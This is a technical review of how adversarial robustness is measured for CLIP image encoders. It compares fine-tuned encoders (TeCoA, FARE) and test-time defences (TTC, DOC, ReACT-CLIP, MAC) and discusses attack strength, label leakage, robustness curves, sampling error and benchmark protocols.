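Jiang and colleagues proposed a variant of TTC called directional orthogonal counterattack (DOC). At each step it adds a random component at right angles to the gradient and carries over part of the previous direction, so that the counterattack explores more widely. It also replaces TTC's threshold with a gradual weight based on the average cosine similarity between the image's embedding and those of several noisy copies. (The paper describes a stable embedding as a sign of a clean image, but its formula gives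 stable images the strongest counterattack, as TTC does.)

These are its average results over 16 datasets, in percent, under PGD-10 at 4/255:

| Method | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.51 | 0.06 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 35.57 | 10.15 |
| FARE⁴ | 46.23 | 3.78 |
| TTC | 55.63 | 21.22 |
| DOC | 58.26 | 31.02 |

The table doesn't compare counterattacks fairly with fine-tuning, because the rows come from different kinds of attack. Robust accuracy in the table is two to eight times as high with a counterattack as with fine-tuning, and clean accuracy is also better preserved. For TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴, PGD used the gradients of the fine-tuned encoder, which is the whole defence. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether the attack on TTC and DOC included the counterattack. Malik and colleagues say it did not, and that TTC, DOC and several related defences were all tested with attacks on the original CLIP,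 which finish before the defence starts.

Results in the DOC paper are consistent with this. TTC scores 21.4% under PGD-10 and 22.0% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack is no better than PGD-10 at fooling CLIP with TTC, even though it is much better at fooling undefended CLIP. DOC's wider search adds 10.4 points under PGD-10 but only 4.1 under AutoAttack.

A consistent comparison would either attack every complete system, including any counterattack, or attack only the original CLIP and pass the same images to all the defences. The second test would probably raise the scores of TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴, since the attack would no longer use their gradients.

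The fine-tuned encoders are also weak examples of their kind. Jiang and colleagues trained them on Tiny ImageNet, and FARE⁴ reaches only 3.78%. Schlarmann and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 FARE encoder on ImageNet at the same budget, and it kept 21.9% at 4/255, though on a somewhat different set of datasets.

### Why repairing an attack is easier than resisting one

Let D(z) be the image that the encoder receives after the defence has altered z, and let M be the margin of the correct class. The defended system is robust on an image only if

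M(D(z)) > 0 for every permitted z.

The usual test finds a permitted image z* that minimises M(z*), ignoring the defence D, and then checks only whether M(D(z*)) is positive. Passing this check is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because z* is only one of the permitted images.

Suppose the budget permits only three altered images, with these margins:

| Image | Margin without the defence | Margin with the defence |
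|---|---|---|
| A | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| B | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | −0.02 |

An attack on undefended CLIP selects A, which has the lowest margin. The defence repairs A, so the test counts the system as robust. An attacker who included the defence in the search would choose C, even though C doesn't fool undefended CLIP. Giving the attack on undefended CLIP more steps only makes it more likely to end at A.

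The limited test does describe a real situation. Malik and colleagues defend it because an attacker can download CLIP but may not know what an operator does to incoming images. The test provides little evidence of security once the defence becomes known, so Carlini and colleagues want evaluations to assume a fully informed attacker. The code for TTC, DOC and ReACT-CLIP is public, so attackers can study these defences.

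### A defence that adjusts to each image

ReACT-CLIP, by Malik and colleagues, addresses the problem of the unknown budget by estimating how much correction each image needs. It corrects the embedding instead of the image. First it adds weak noise and stronger noise to the image and measures how far the embedding moves in each case, d₁ and d₂. The relative increase,

G = (d₂ − d₁) / d₁,

tends to grow with the attack budget. The method then makes ten noisy copies of the image with a noise scale of 0.03 + 0.042G, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and averages their embeddings. Finally it moves the original embedding towards that average and the same distance again beyond it. With G = 1 the noise scale is 0.072, and with G = 4 it is 0.198.

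ReACT-CLIP uses a second measurement to decide whether to make the correction. It compares the class probabilities for the image with those for a slightly transformed copy, adds the difference to G, and leaves the embedding unchanged if the sum is below 0.7. Among images that CLIP classifies correctly, this rule leaves 95.4% of clean ones unchanged and triggers a correction for 93.2% of those attacked at 1/255 and nearly all of those attacked at larger budgets.

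Malik and colleagues compared it with TTC, DOC and MAC. Kim and Um proposed MAC, a counterattack guided by several altered views of the image. The table shows average accuracy in percent over 12 datasets under PGD-10.

| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| DOC | 62.9 | 43.7 | 32.4 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
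| MAC | 66.1 | 23.7 | 33.3 | 19.0 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 58.9 |

The test also checks the earlier results, though a rival team ran it. On these 12 datasets at 4/255, the TTC paper reports an average of 21.2% and the DOC paper reports 33.1%, both close to the new measurements. The published scores are therefore reproducible under the same kind of attack.

ReACT-CLIP's nearly flat curve shows that its correction scales with the strength of a standard attack, even beyond 16/255, the largest budget used to calibrate it. The calibration used PGD-10 on Caltech-256, which is also one of the 12 test datasets, but the method does well on the others too. However, the curve is not plausible evidence of true robustness, because an attacker should do far more damage at 32/255 than at 1/255. An attack that hardly benefits from a budget 32 times as large is one of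 the warning signs of gradient masking described earlier, but a simpler explanation here is that the attack never searches for images that defeat the defence.

### What a hundred steps add

Malik and colleagues repeated the test with PGD-100 on nine of the datasets. The next table compares the two attacks at 4/255 on those nine. The 10-step averages are calculated from the results for each dataset.

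| Method | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 23.4 | 31.3 | +8.0 |
| DOC | 33.1 | 43.0 | +9.9 |
| MAC | 33.2 | 48.6 | +15.5 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 60.3 | 63.7 | +3.4 |

Every defence scores higher against the longer attack, probably because a longer attack on CLIP leaves clearer traces that the defence can use. Malik and colleagues found that G was somewhat larger after 100 steps than after ten at the same budget, so ReACT-CLIP applies a larger correction.

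The lower score is the better estimate of robustness, because an attacker with 100 steps could stop after ten. The rise with more steps therefore doesn't mean that the defended systems are safer against longer attacks.

At a budget of 16/255, ReACT-CLIP averages 58.8% on the nine datasets with PGD-10 and 64.3% with PGD-100. Ten steps of 1/255 can't reach the edge of that budget, but since the score is higher with 100 steps, too few steps don't explain why it is high. Neither attack takes the defence into account, however, and extra steps can't correct for that.

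The longer attack can overstate robustness. On the nine datasets, MAC scores 24.0% under PGD-10 at 1/255 and 48.6% under PGD-100 at 4/255. True robustness can't rise with the budget, so if MAC used the same settings in both tests, the second score is about 25 points too high, apart from random variation in the defence.

### When the attack reveals the label

A scoring error can inflate the results further. PGD raises the loss for the true class, even on images that CLIP already misclassifies. The perturbation then points away from the true class, so a defence that reverses it can make CLIP classify the image correctly. This counts as a successful defence, although CLIP was wrong before the attack. Malik and colleagues call this label leakage.

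The leakage occurs in two earlier methods that also average the embeddings of noisy copies. With strong correction, accuracy under attack at 16/255 reached 85.3%, although CLIP classifies only 66.5% of the clean images correctly. The same correction fixed almost none of the images that CLIP misclassifies without an attack. At the published settings of Defend-CLIP, one of the two methods, leakage added 3.7 percentage points to accuracy at 1/255 and 4.5 at 4/255.

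Test-time counterattacks (TTC) seem to be affected too. On PCAM at 1/255, Jiang and colleagues report higher accuracy for TTC under attack (65.1%) than on clean images (53.1%), which could not happen with a worst-case attack.

Malik and colleagues avoid the error by attacking only images that CLIP classifies correctly. This corrects the count, but the test's underlying weakness remains, because the perturbations on those images also carry information about the true class, and the defence may be using it. An attacker who knew the defence would try to avoid leaving that information in the perturbation.

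### Budget, steps or knowledge of the defence

The budget has the largest measured effect on the counterattacks, TTC and DOC. In the 12-dataset test, raising it from 1/255 to 16/255 lowers TTC's score by 26.8 points and DOC's by 41.6. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 100 at 4/255 increases their scores by 8 to 10 points, although a stronger attack should lower them. ReACT-CLIP's score hardly changes with either setting.

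An attacker's knowledge of the defence probably matters more than the budget or the number of steps. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* accepts that attacks designed for a particular defence can defeat test-time methods. It outlines an attack that takes TTC's counterattack into account, but gives no results for it. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues report adaptive attacks on their methods. The best indication comes from the older defences described earlier, several of which lost all their robustness when Athalye and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues used attacks that took the defence into account.

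If an attacker cancels the counterattack, the remaining accuracy depends on the encoder. At 1/255, TTC scores 39.2% on the original CLIP and 33.9% on the FARE encoder. Without the counterattack, CLIP would fall to 2.7% and FARE to 20.0%, so TTC may be safer on FARE despite the lower published score.

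## When does the ranking of two encoders reverse?

The ranking of two encoders reverses when their robustness curves cross. Typically, one encoder has higher clean accuracy but loses accuracy faster as the perturbation budget grows, so it ranks higher only at small budgets. A ranking can also change because of sampling error, or because differently trained encoders share a name across two papers.

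### Where two curves cross

The tests by Schlarmann and colleagues contain two clear examples. The table gives the first encoder's lead over the second, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE² over TeCoA⁴, average of 13 datasets | +12.8 | +0.8 | −11.4 |
| TeCoA² over TeCoA⁴, ImageNet | +5.0 | +1.7 | −7.0 |

If both curves were straight lines, with clean accuracies a₁ and a₂ and losses of b₁ and b₂ points per 1/255, they would cross at

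ε* = (a₁ − a₂) / (b₁ − b₂).

Between 0 and 4/255, FARE² loses an average of 11.6 points per 1/255 and TeCoA⁴ loses 5.6. Dividing FARE²'s 12.8-point lead at zero perturbation by the 6.0-point difference between these rates puts the crossing at about 2.1/255. On ImageNet, the same formula gives about 1.7/255, which is too low because TeCoA² loses accuracy faster above 2/255 than below it. Interpolating between the ImageNet results at 2/255 and 4/255 gives a crossing at about 2.4/255.

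The budget at which the ranking reverses also varies between datasets. At 2/255, FARE² is ahead of TeCoA⁴ on nine of the 13 datasets, but at 4/255 it is behind on all of them. On the other four, TeCoA⁴ is already ahead at 2/255. On Oxford Pets, FARE² and TeCoA⁴ are nearly level at 2/255, with 68.3% and 68.0%, but at 4/255 FARE² has 27.9% and TeCoA⁴ has 55.2%.

### The case against a single budget

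In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed replacing "point-wise" measures, which give accuracy at one budget, with robustness curves. They consider the choice of budget and norm somewhat arbitrary. One of their examples, taken from earlier work, shows how two curves can cross.

Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The d weak features each have mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Classifier A averages the weak features and takes the sign, while classifier B uses only the strong feature. An attacker with budget ε can shift every weak feature by ε towards the wrong side, so the accuracies are

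A: Φ(√d · (η − ε)), and B: p for any ε below 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With d = 10,000, η = 0.02 and p = 0.9, A starts at 97.7%, falls to 84.1% at ε = 0.01 and has only 2.3% left at 0.04. B stays at 90% throughout. The curves cross at about 0.007. A is more accurate on clean inputs because it combines many weak clues, and it is fragile because the attacker can shift all of them at once.

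Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, argue that either of two classifiers can look much better depending on which single budget is chosen. In their simplest example, both classifiers label every clean point correctly. At a budget of ε, the first misclassifies half the points and the second misclassifies none. At 2ε, the first still misclassifies half, but the second misclassifies all of them. This happens because the smallest perturbation that causes an error in the first classifier is below ε for half the points and above 2ε for the rest, while for the second it is between ε and 2ε for every point.

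They also prove that two robustness curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget in the first set and the other is better at every budget in the second. The proof places the data on a line, with a gap between the class on the left and the class on the right. One classifier puts its boundary at the left edge of the gap and the other at the right edge. As the budget grows, attacks make the first classifier misclassify more points on the left and the second misclassify more points on the right. The lead alternates because the points on the two sides are placed at staggered distances from the gap.

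Risse and colleagues show that this happens with trained networks too. They tested small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, trained for robustness with four methods. The table gives their error rates converted to robust accuracy in percent.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Adversarial training with larger margins | 58 | 37 | 16 |
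| Robust loss based on a provable bound | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Larger margins under several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255, though only by about one point at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range commonly used for CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 adversarial robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues were still arguing for using the whole curve.

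When two full curves cross, neither encoder is more robust at every budget, so the tester still has to decide which budgets matter. Risse and colleagues suggest using the data to decide. In their samples, the closest images from different classes differ by at most 0.27 per pixel value in CIFAR-10 and 0.07 in a set of German traffic signs. By the halfway argument given earlier, no classifier can be fully robust on those samples at budgets above about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and 9/255 for the traffic signs. The crossings near 2/255 are far below both limits.

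### Is the gap larger than the sampling error?

Schlarmann and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images per dataset, and another 1,000 would have given slightly different results. If the accuracy is p and the number of images n, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.43 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over 13 datasets divides it by √13, which gives about 0.4 points. The difference between two encoders tested on separate samples has a larger standard error, about 0.6 points, because both measurements vary. Gaps of up to about 1.2 points, or two standard errors, can therefore arise by chance.

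By this standard, FARE²'s lead over TeCoA⁴ at 2/255 is not established, since it is only 0.8 points. The crossing is well supported, because the gaps on clean images and at 4/255 are both more than ten points. Allowing for the error at 2/255, the curves cross between about 1.9/255 and 2.3/255. For a single dataset such as ImageNet, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so TeCoA²'s 1.7-point lead at 2/255 could be due to chance, but its 7.0-point deficit at 4/255 is unlikely to be.

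Two other leads in the same results are only 0.5 points: TeCoA² over FARE² at 2/255, and FARE⁴ over TeCoA⁴ at 4/255. Neither is evidence of a real difference, and in each case one dataset accounts for nearly the whole gap. Without the EuroSAT satellite images, TeCoA² and FARE² both average 46.2%. Without PCAM, where FARE⁴ scores at chance level, FARE⁴ averages 31.0% and TeCoA⁴ averages 30.9%.

Testing both encoders on the same images gives a sharper comparison. Images that both classify correctly under attack, or that both get wrong, don't affect the difference. Only the disagreements do. If b images survive only with the first encoder and c only with the second, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n and its standard error is approximately

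√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

Suppose the first encoder gets 440 of 1,000 attacked images right and the second gets 420. On separate samples, the 2.0-point gap would have a standard error of 2.2 points and could easily be due to chance. Now suppose the images are the same and both encoders get 400 of them right, so only the first is right on b = 40 images and only the second on c = 20. The standard error falls to 0.8 points, and the gap is probably real. Using the same images reduces the standard error more when the encoders agree more often. Encoders fine-tuned from the same CLIP model probably agree often, since an image that is easy for one tends to be easy for the other.

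If Schlarmann and colleagues used the same images for every encoder, their comparisons are more precise than the estimates above suggest. Readers can't calculate how much more precise, because average accuracies alone don't give b and c. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs, which a team can measure only by fine-tuning each encoder several times.

### Same training budget or same clean accuracy?

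FARE² and TeCoA⁴ differ in both loss and training budget, so the reversal in their ranking doesn't show which loss is better. Comparing encoders with equal training budgets can separate the two effects. The next table gives FARE's lead over TeCoA in average zero-shot accuracy, using encoders from Schlarmann and colleagues and from Waseda and colleagues, who largely followed the same training recipe.

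| Encoder, training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 1/255 | +7.4 | −0.2 | −6.5 | −6.7 |
| ViT-L/14, 2/255 | +7.0 | – | −0.5 | −6.5 |
| ViT-L/14, 4/255 | +6.9 | – | +3.6 | +0.5 |
| ViT-B/16, 4/255 (Waseda and colleagues) | +7.0 | – | – | +0.6 |

In all four pairs, FARE starts about seven points ahead, and the two methods are roughly level at the training budget. TeCoA leads wherever there are results above that budget. This pattern doesn't hold for every recipe. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* gives results for both methods trained on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 with shorter training attacks. At that budget, FARE averages 20.0%, already 6.5 points behind TeCoA's 26.5%.

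The ranking under attack at 4/255 depends on whether the encoders are matched by training budget or by clean accuracy. When both are trained at 2/255, FARE is 6.5 points worse than TeCoA. However, FARE⁴ and TeCoA² have nearly the same average clean accuracy (61.1% and 60.0%), and FARE⁴ leads by 5.4 points at 4/255 and by 2.3 points at 2/255.

Both comparisons are valid. Using equal training budgets shows the effect of changing the loss while the training attack's limit stays fixed. But someone choosing an encoder usually wants to know which method is more robust at the same clean accuracy. Developers can often reach the clean accuracy they want by adjusting the training budget, so they have no practical reason to use the same budget for both methods.

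FARE⁴ and TeCoA² match in clean accuracy only on average. FARE⁴ is 13.7 points more accurate than TeCoA² on clean car images and 9.8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA uses in training, TeCoA² is more accurate on clean images and at both attack budgets.

How much of the 11.4-point gap between FARE² and TeCoA⁴ at 4/255 is due to the loss and how much to the training budget depends on which is changed first. Going from FARE² to FARE⁴ adds 11.9 points, and then switching to TeCoA⁴ takes away 0.5. Switching the loss first, from FARE² to TeCoA², adds 6.5 points, and raising the training budget then adds 4.9. The order matters because a larger training budget helps FARE more than TeCoA at this test budget.

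### One name, different encoders

Reported scores for encoders labelled FARE⁴ differ widely at a test budget of 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues report an average of 32.4%, and Jiang and colleagues report 3.78%. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports 3.67%, with almost the same clean accuracy as Jiang and colleagues, so those two encoders probably share a training recipe. TeCoA⁴ leads FARE⁴ by 6.4 points in the tests of Jiang and colleagues, but Schlarmann and colleagues find them level.

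| | Schlarmann and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 |
| Fine-tuning images | ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet |
| Test datasets | 13 | 16, of which 11 are the same |
| Attack | Two attacks of 100 steps | PGD-10 |
| Average at 4/255 | 32.4% | 3.78% |

The effect of encoder size is the easiest to isolate. Schlarmann and colleagues' ViT-B/32 version of FARE⁴ averaged 21.9% in the same tests, so the smaller encoder accounts for about 10.5 points of the gap.

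The choice of datasets explains little of the remaining gap. The averages are 31.9% and 4.8% on the 11 datasets that both teams used, and 27.7% and 3.2% when CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 are excluded because differences in image size could affect the attack.

Datasets can matter much more in other comparisons. Waseda and colleagues tested the public ViT-L/14 weights for FARE at 4/255 and got an average of 25.5% over 12 zero-shot datasets, seven points below the original 32.4%. On the ten datasets that the two tests share, the averages are 28.1% and 28.6%, so the encoder is evidently the same and nearly all of the gap comes from the list of datasets.

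The attacks can't explain the low FARE⁴ score either, because Jiang and colleagues used the shorter attack, which should, if anything, have given a higher score. Waseda and colleagues provide a closer comparison, since they also ran PGD-10 at 4/255 on images of 224 by 224 pixels. On the 14 zero-shot datasets common to both papers, Waseda and colleagues' FARE encoder averages 26.3%, while Jiang and colleagues' averages 4.3%. The encoders differ slightly in architecture (ViT-B/16 against ViT-B/32), but the main remaining difference is the fine-tuning.

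ImageNet results for ViT-B/32 are consistent with this. Schlarmann and colleagues' encoder keeps 14.8% accuracy at 4/255 under their stronger attack, while Jiang and colleagues' encoder keeps 0.83% under PGD-10. Part of this gap may come from training the first encoder on ImageNet images, though its training method, FARE, doesn't use their labels.

The fine-tuning itself differs in several ways, and their effects can't be separated from these results. Tiny ImageNet is far smaller and less varied than ImageNet, with only 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. The training attack was probably weaker too. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* describes two training steps of 1/255 each for its encoders trained at 1/255, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues used ten steps of 1/255. If the 4/255 version kept the two short steps, the training attack could move a pixel value only 2/255 from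 its starting point, half the distance that the superscript suggests. The learning rate was also five times as high, at 5 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 10⁻⁵.

Fine-tuning a ViT-B/32 on Tiny ImageNet with ten training steps and the lower learning rate would show how much of the gap comes from the images rather than the rest of the training recipe.

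## How should robust encoders be compared?

A fair comparison tests every encoder on the same images at the same budgets, and strengthens the attack until accuracy stops falling. It reports each encoder's accuracy at several budgets, because the encoder that is most accurate at a small budget may not be at a larger one. This takes more compute than a test at one budget, but less than it might seem, because once a quick attack succeeds on an image, that encoder needs no further testing on it.

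### What the existing standards cover

The checklist by Carlini and colleagues standardises evaluation practices and suggests attacks to try, but it does not prescribe settings such as the perturbation budget or dataset. They included each item because it would have exposed a mistake in some published evaluation. They warn readers not to follow the checklist blindly, since a useless defence could pass every item.

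RobustBench fixes the settings. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues attack every model at 4/255 on the same 5,000 randomly chosen images, whose identifiers they have published. They run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures, and the leaderboard also shows the result of any other attack that gives a lower accuracy. Almost all the listed models were built to be robust, though each CIFAR-10 leaderboard also includes one ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds reference accuracies for ordinary models, so readers can see how much clean accuracy the robust ones lose.

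A third benchmark, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), ranks attacks instead of models. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack's score measures how close its robustness curve comes to the curve formed by the best result from any attack on each image. No attack scored 100%, which supports using more than one.

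None of these covers zero-shot CLIP encoders. A CLIP encoder with ImageNet class texts could enter RobustBench as an ImageNet classifier, but that would test it only on ImageNet, the dataset on which TeCoA trains. There seems to be no equivalent leaderboard for zero-shot classification. Instead, researchers informally treat the protocol of Schlarmann and colleagues as a standard. Wang and colleagues used its two 100-step attacks and 1,000 random images per dataset for ΔCLIP. *CLIPure* (2025), which introduces a defence that cleans up the image embedding, follows the protocol on the same 13 datasets at 2/255 and 4/255. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which also makes the text encoder robust, tests 1,000 random images from each of 13 datasets too. But different papers may sample different images, so a gap of a point or two between their results may come from the sampling.

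### A curve that covers every training budget

The comparison should include accuracy on clean images and under attack at every budget used to train any of the encoders, plus at least one larger budget. For encoders trained at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, this means testing all of them at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. If each encoder were tested only at its own training budget, the attacks would differ in strength and the scores wouldn't be comparable. The larger budget is meant to identify encoders like TGA-ZSR, whose accuracy collapsed just above its training budget.

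Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, because an attack that still fails with no limit on the change must be faulty. For CLIP, one run at 128/255 on about 100 images is enough for this check. At that budget, every image can be turned the same uniform grey, so with ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. If measured accuracy were 40%, at least three quarters of the images still classified correctly would have adversarial versions that the attack missed.

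An encoder that gives the same answer for every image, as FARE⁴ appears to do on PCAM, fails this check even when the attack is sound.

### Strengthening the attack

The step size should be a fixed fraction of the budget. Huang and colleagues used ε/4 and ε/10 for every number of steps, so even ten steps can reach the edge of any budget. Attacks that adjust the step size as they run do better, and Cinà and colleagues found that none of their top-ranked attacks used a constant step size.

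The tester then doubles the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million. They also note that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so there is no natural limit on the number of steps.

Testing the effect of doubling the number of attack steps requires only a sample of the images that survived the first attack. If none of 200 sampled survivors fail when the attack goes from 100 to 200 steps, the share of all survivors that would fail is probably below 1.5%. That is precise enough to compare encoders whose robust accuracy differs by ten points, but too imprecise if they differ by only one point.

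Convergence doesn't rule out masked gradients, so the next check is a different kind of attack. A targeted attack with another loss adds more than a second version of PGD, which adds little. Square Attack is the best test for masking because it needs no gradients. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.4%.

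Evaluators should combine the results of several attacks image by image. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 60 out of 100, and another breaks images 21 to 80. Each leaves an accuracy of 40%, but only 20 images survive both, so the accuracy to report is 20%. Combining the results also avoids the unhelpful conclusion that encoder A is better against one attack and encoder B against another.

Implementations of the same attack can score very differently. On ImageNet under ℓ∞ budgets, Cinà and colleagues scored the original Auto-PGD code at 39.1% and another library's version at 97%. The first used cross-entropy and the second used the DLR loss by default, which may explain the gap. A paper should therefore give the loss, step size, number of starts and library as well as the attack's name and step count.

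### The same test for every encoder

A comparison should test every encoder on the same listed images and measure clean accuracy on those images too. It must also use the same class texts for every encoder, and for both the attack and the classifier. The final attack should run in single precision for every encoder. Software versions also matter slightly. Croce and colleagues saw clean accuracy change by up to 0.16 points between versions, or eight images out of 5,000.

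Image size is harder to equalise, because encoders accept different sizes. RobustBench lets every model keep its own input size and cropping, applies a budget of 4/255 to all of them, and treats the size as part of the model's design. This is also reasonable for CLIP encoders, as long as the tester applies the budget at the same stage for each one.

Repeating an attack with new random seeds captures little of the uncertainty in robust accuracy. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.02 points. The ImageNet model in that group had 25.3% robust accuracy on 5,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so an error bar based on seeds alone would be far too short. Publishing which images survived is better because anyone can then calculate the paired standard error described in the previous section.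 Measuring how much the encoders themselves vary requires retraining them, and a team that can't retrain should say that its ranking applies to these particular weights.

### Defences that act at test time

RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that use randomness, and models that run an optimisation when classifying an image. These rules would exclude the counterattack defence TTC, which uses randomness and runs an optimisation, and ReACT-CLIP, which uses randomness by averaging noisy copies. Croce and colleagues exclude these kinds of defences because no standard attack tests them reliably, and they plan to admit them if such an attack appears. They don't claim that all of these defences are weak.

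Until then, each defence needs an attack built for it. The attack has to run through the whole system, including the counterattack, and average its gradient over the defence's random choices. Carlini and colleagues suggest two ways to check that such an attack works. The first is to fix the randomness to one value. If the attack still fails, it probably has an error. The second is to remove the defence and confirm that the attack breaks the remaining system.

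Scores from attacks that ignore the defence should be listed separately from scores from attacks that account for it. Kim and Um report that their defence, MAC, keeps 82.0% accuracy on Caltech-101 under one step at 1/255 and 80.6% under 100 steps at 4/255. The attack, as they define it, maximises the loss of CLIP alone, so these scores measure how well MAC repairs the effects of an attack on CLIP and shouldn't be compared directly with those of a fine-tuned encoder.

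### Can one number replace the curve?

Leaderboards and abstracts need short summaries, and the three common ones rank FARE² and TeCoA⁴ differently. At budgets of 0, 2/255 and 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues measured average accuracies of 67.0%, 43.1% and 20.5% for FARE² and 54.2%, 42.3% and 31.9% for TeCoA⁴.

The simplest comparison uses robust accuracy at one perturbation budget, but it doesn't show how the encoders perform at other budgets. For example, they are nearly tied at 2/255, but TeCoA⁴ is far ahead at 4/255.

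The area under the robustness curve, up to a largest budget E, is

A = ∫₀ᴱ R(ε) dε,

and A/E is the average accuracy over all budgets from 0 to E. With straight lines between the three measured points and budgets in units of 1/255, the areas are

FARE²: 2 × (67.0 + 43.1)/2 + 2 × (43.1 + 20.5)/2 = 173.7

TeCoA⁴: 2 × (54.2 + 42.3)/2 + 2 × (42.3 + 31.9)/2 = 170.7.

Dividing by 4 gives 43.4% for FARE² and 42.7% for TeCoA⁴. The encoders look almost identical because FARE²'s lead at small budgets offsets TeCoA⁴'s lead at large ones. Which encoder ranks higher also depends on E. If TeCoA⁴ kept its 11.4-point lead beyond 4/255, it would have the larger area for any E above about 4.3/255.

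Three points on the curve also don't determine the area under it very well. The only certain constraint is that the true curve never rises, which allows an average anywhere from 31.8% to 55.1% for FARE² and from 37.1% to 48.3% for TeCoA⁴. The real curves are probably close to straight, but a difference of 0.8 percentage points is still too small to show which encoder is more robust.

Cinà and colleagues warn that areas aren't directly comparable between models with different clean accuracies. Higher accuracy on clean images raises the area. Dividing each average by clean accuracy removes this effect and changes the results to 65% for FARE² and 79% for TeCoA⁴, but an encoder can then score well even if it gets few clean images right.

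The median breaking point is the budget at which half of the images fail. Carlini and colleagues consider the mean or median the most useful single number for attacks with no fixed budget. If images misclassified before any attack count as zero, the median is about 1.4/255 for FARE² and 0.7/255 for TeCoA⁴. The order reverses among only the images that each encoder classifies correctly before the attack, where the median is 2.8/255 for FARE² and above 4/255 for TeCoA⁴.

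| Summary | FARE² | TeCoA⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 2/255 | 43.1% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy at 4/255 | 20.5% | 31.9% |
| Average accuracy from 0 to 4/255 | 43.4% | 42.7% |
| The same, divided by clean accuracy | 65% | 79% |
| Median breaking point, all images | 1.4/255 | 0.7/255 |
| Median breaking point, correctly classified images | 2.8/255 | above 4/255 |

The median doesn't show how widely the breaking points vary. When computed over all images, it is also zero for any encoder with clean accuracy below 50%. The ViT-B/32 FARE encoder trained at 4/255 has 48.6% clean accuracy, so its median is zero, although it classifies 21.9% of images correctly at 4/255.

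If there is room for only one robustness figure, accuracy at a stated budget is the best choice, reported alongside clean accuracy. It is easy to interpret, and readers can see how large a perturbation the attacker is allowed. The area under the accuracy-budget curve and the median smallest successful perturbation look more complete, but they depend on choices that are easier to overlook.

### What a thorough test costs

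Long attacks are expensive. For the 42 encoders of Huang and colleagues, going from 10 to 200 steps raised the attack time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. (An appendix gives these figures as a range per encoder, but totals are more plausible. The short test took about 3.9 million gradients, or 500 per second over 2.15 hours, a believable speed for a modern GPU.)

Evaluators can save compute by running the long attack only on encoders whose short-attack scores are likely to overstate their robustness. In this group, 17 encoders lost at least 20 points when the attack grew from 10 to 200 steps. Suppose a team can run the long test on only 11 encoders. Choosing the 11 with the highest survival after ten steps, as someone looking for the best encoder naturally would, finds 5 of the 17, compared with an average of 4.5 for random choice. Choosing by drift, the extra drop in margin from ten steps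 compared with one, finds 11 of the 17. If every encoder takes the same amount of compute to test, the total is about 13 GPU-hours instead of 41.

This selection still misses six fragile encoders, and would miss two even with 21 long tests. Their inflated scores shouldn't be ranked alongside 200-step scores, and the final choice has to be among encoders that went through the long test. The evidence is also limited to ordinary encoders at a small budget. Extra steps didn't lower the scores of the four adversarially trained encoders at that budget, so nobody yet knows whether drift can identify which fine-tuned CLIP encoders are fragile at 4/255.

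The other way to save compute is to run the least demanding attacks first and apply each later attack only to the images that the earlier ones failed to break, as Schlarmann and colleagues did in their captioning tests. Robust encoders then take much more compute to test than weak ones.

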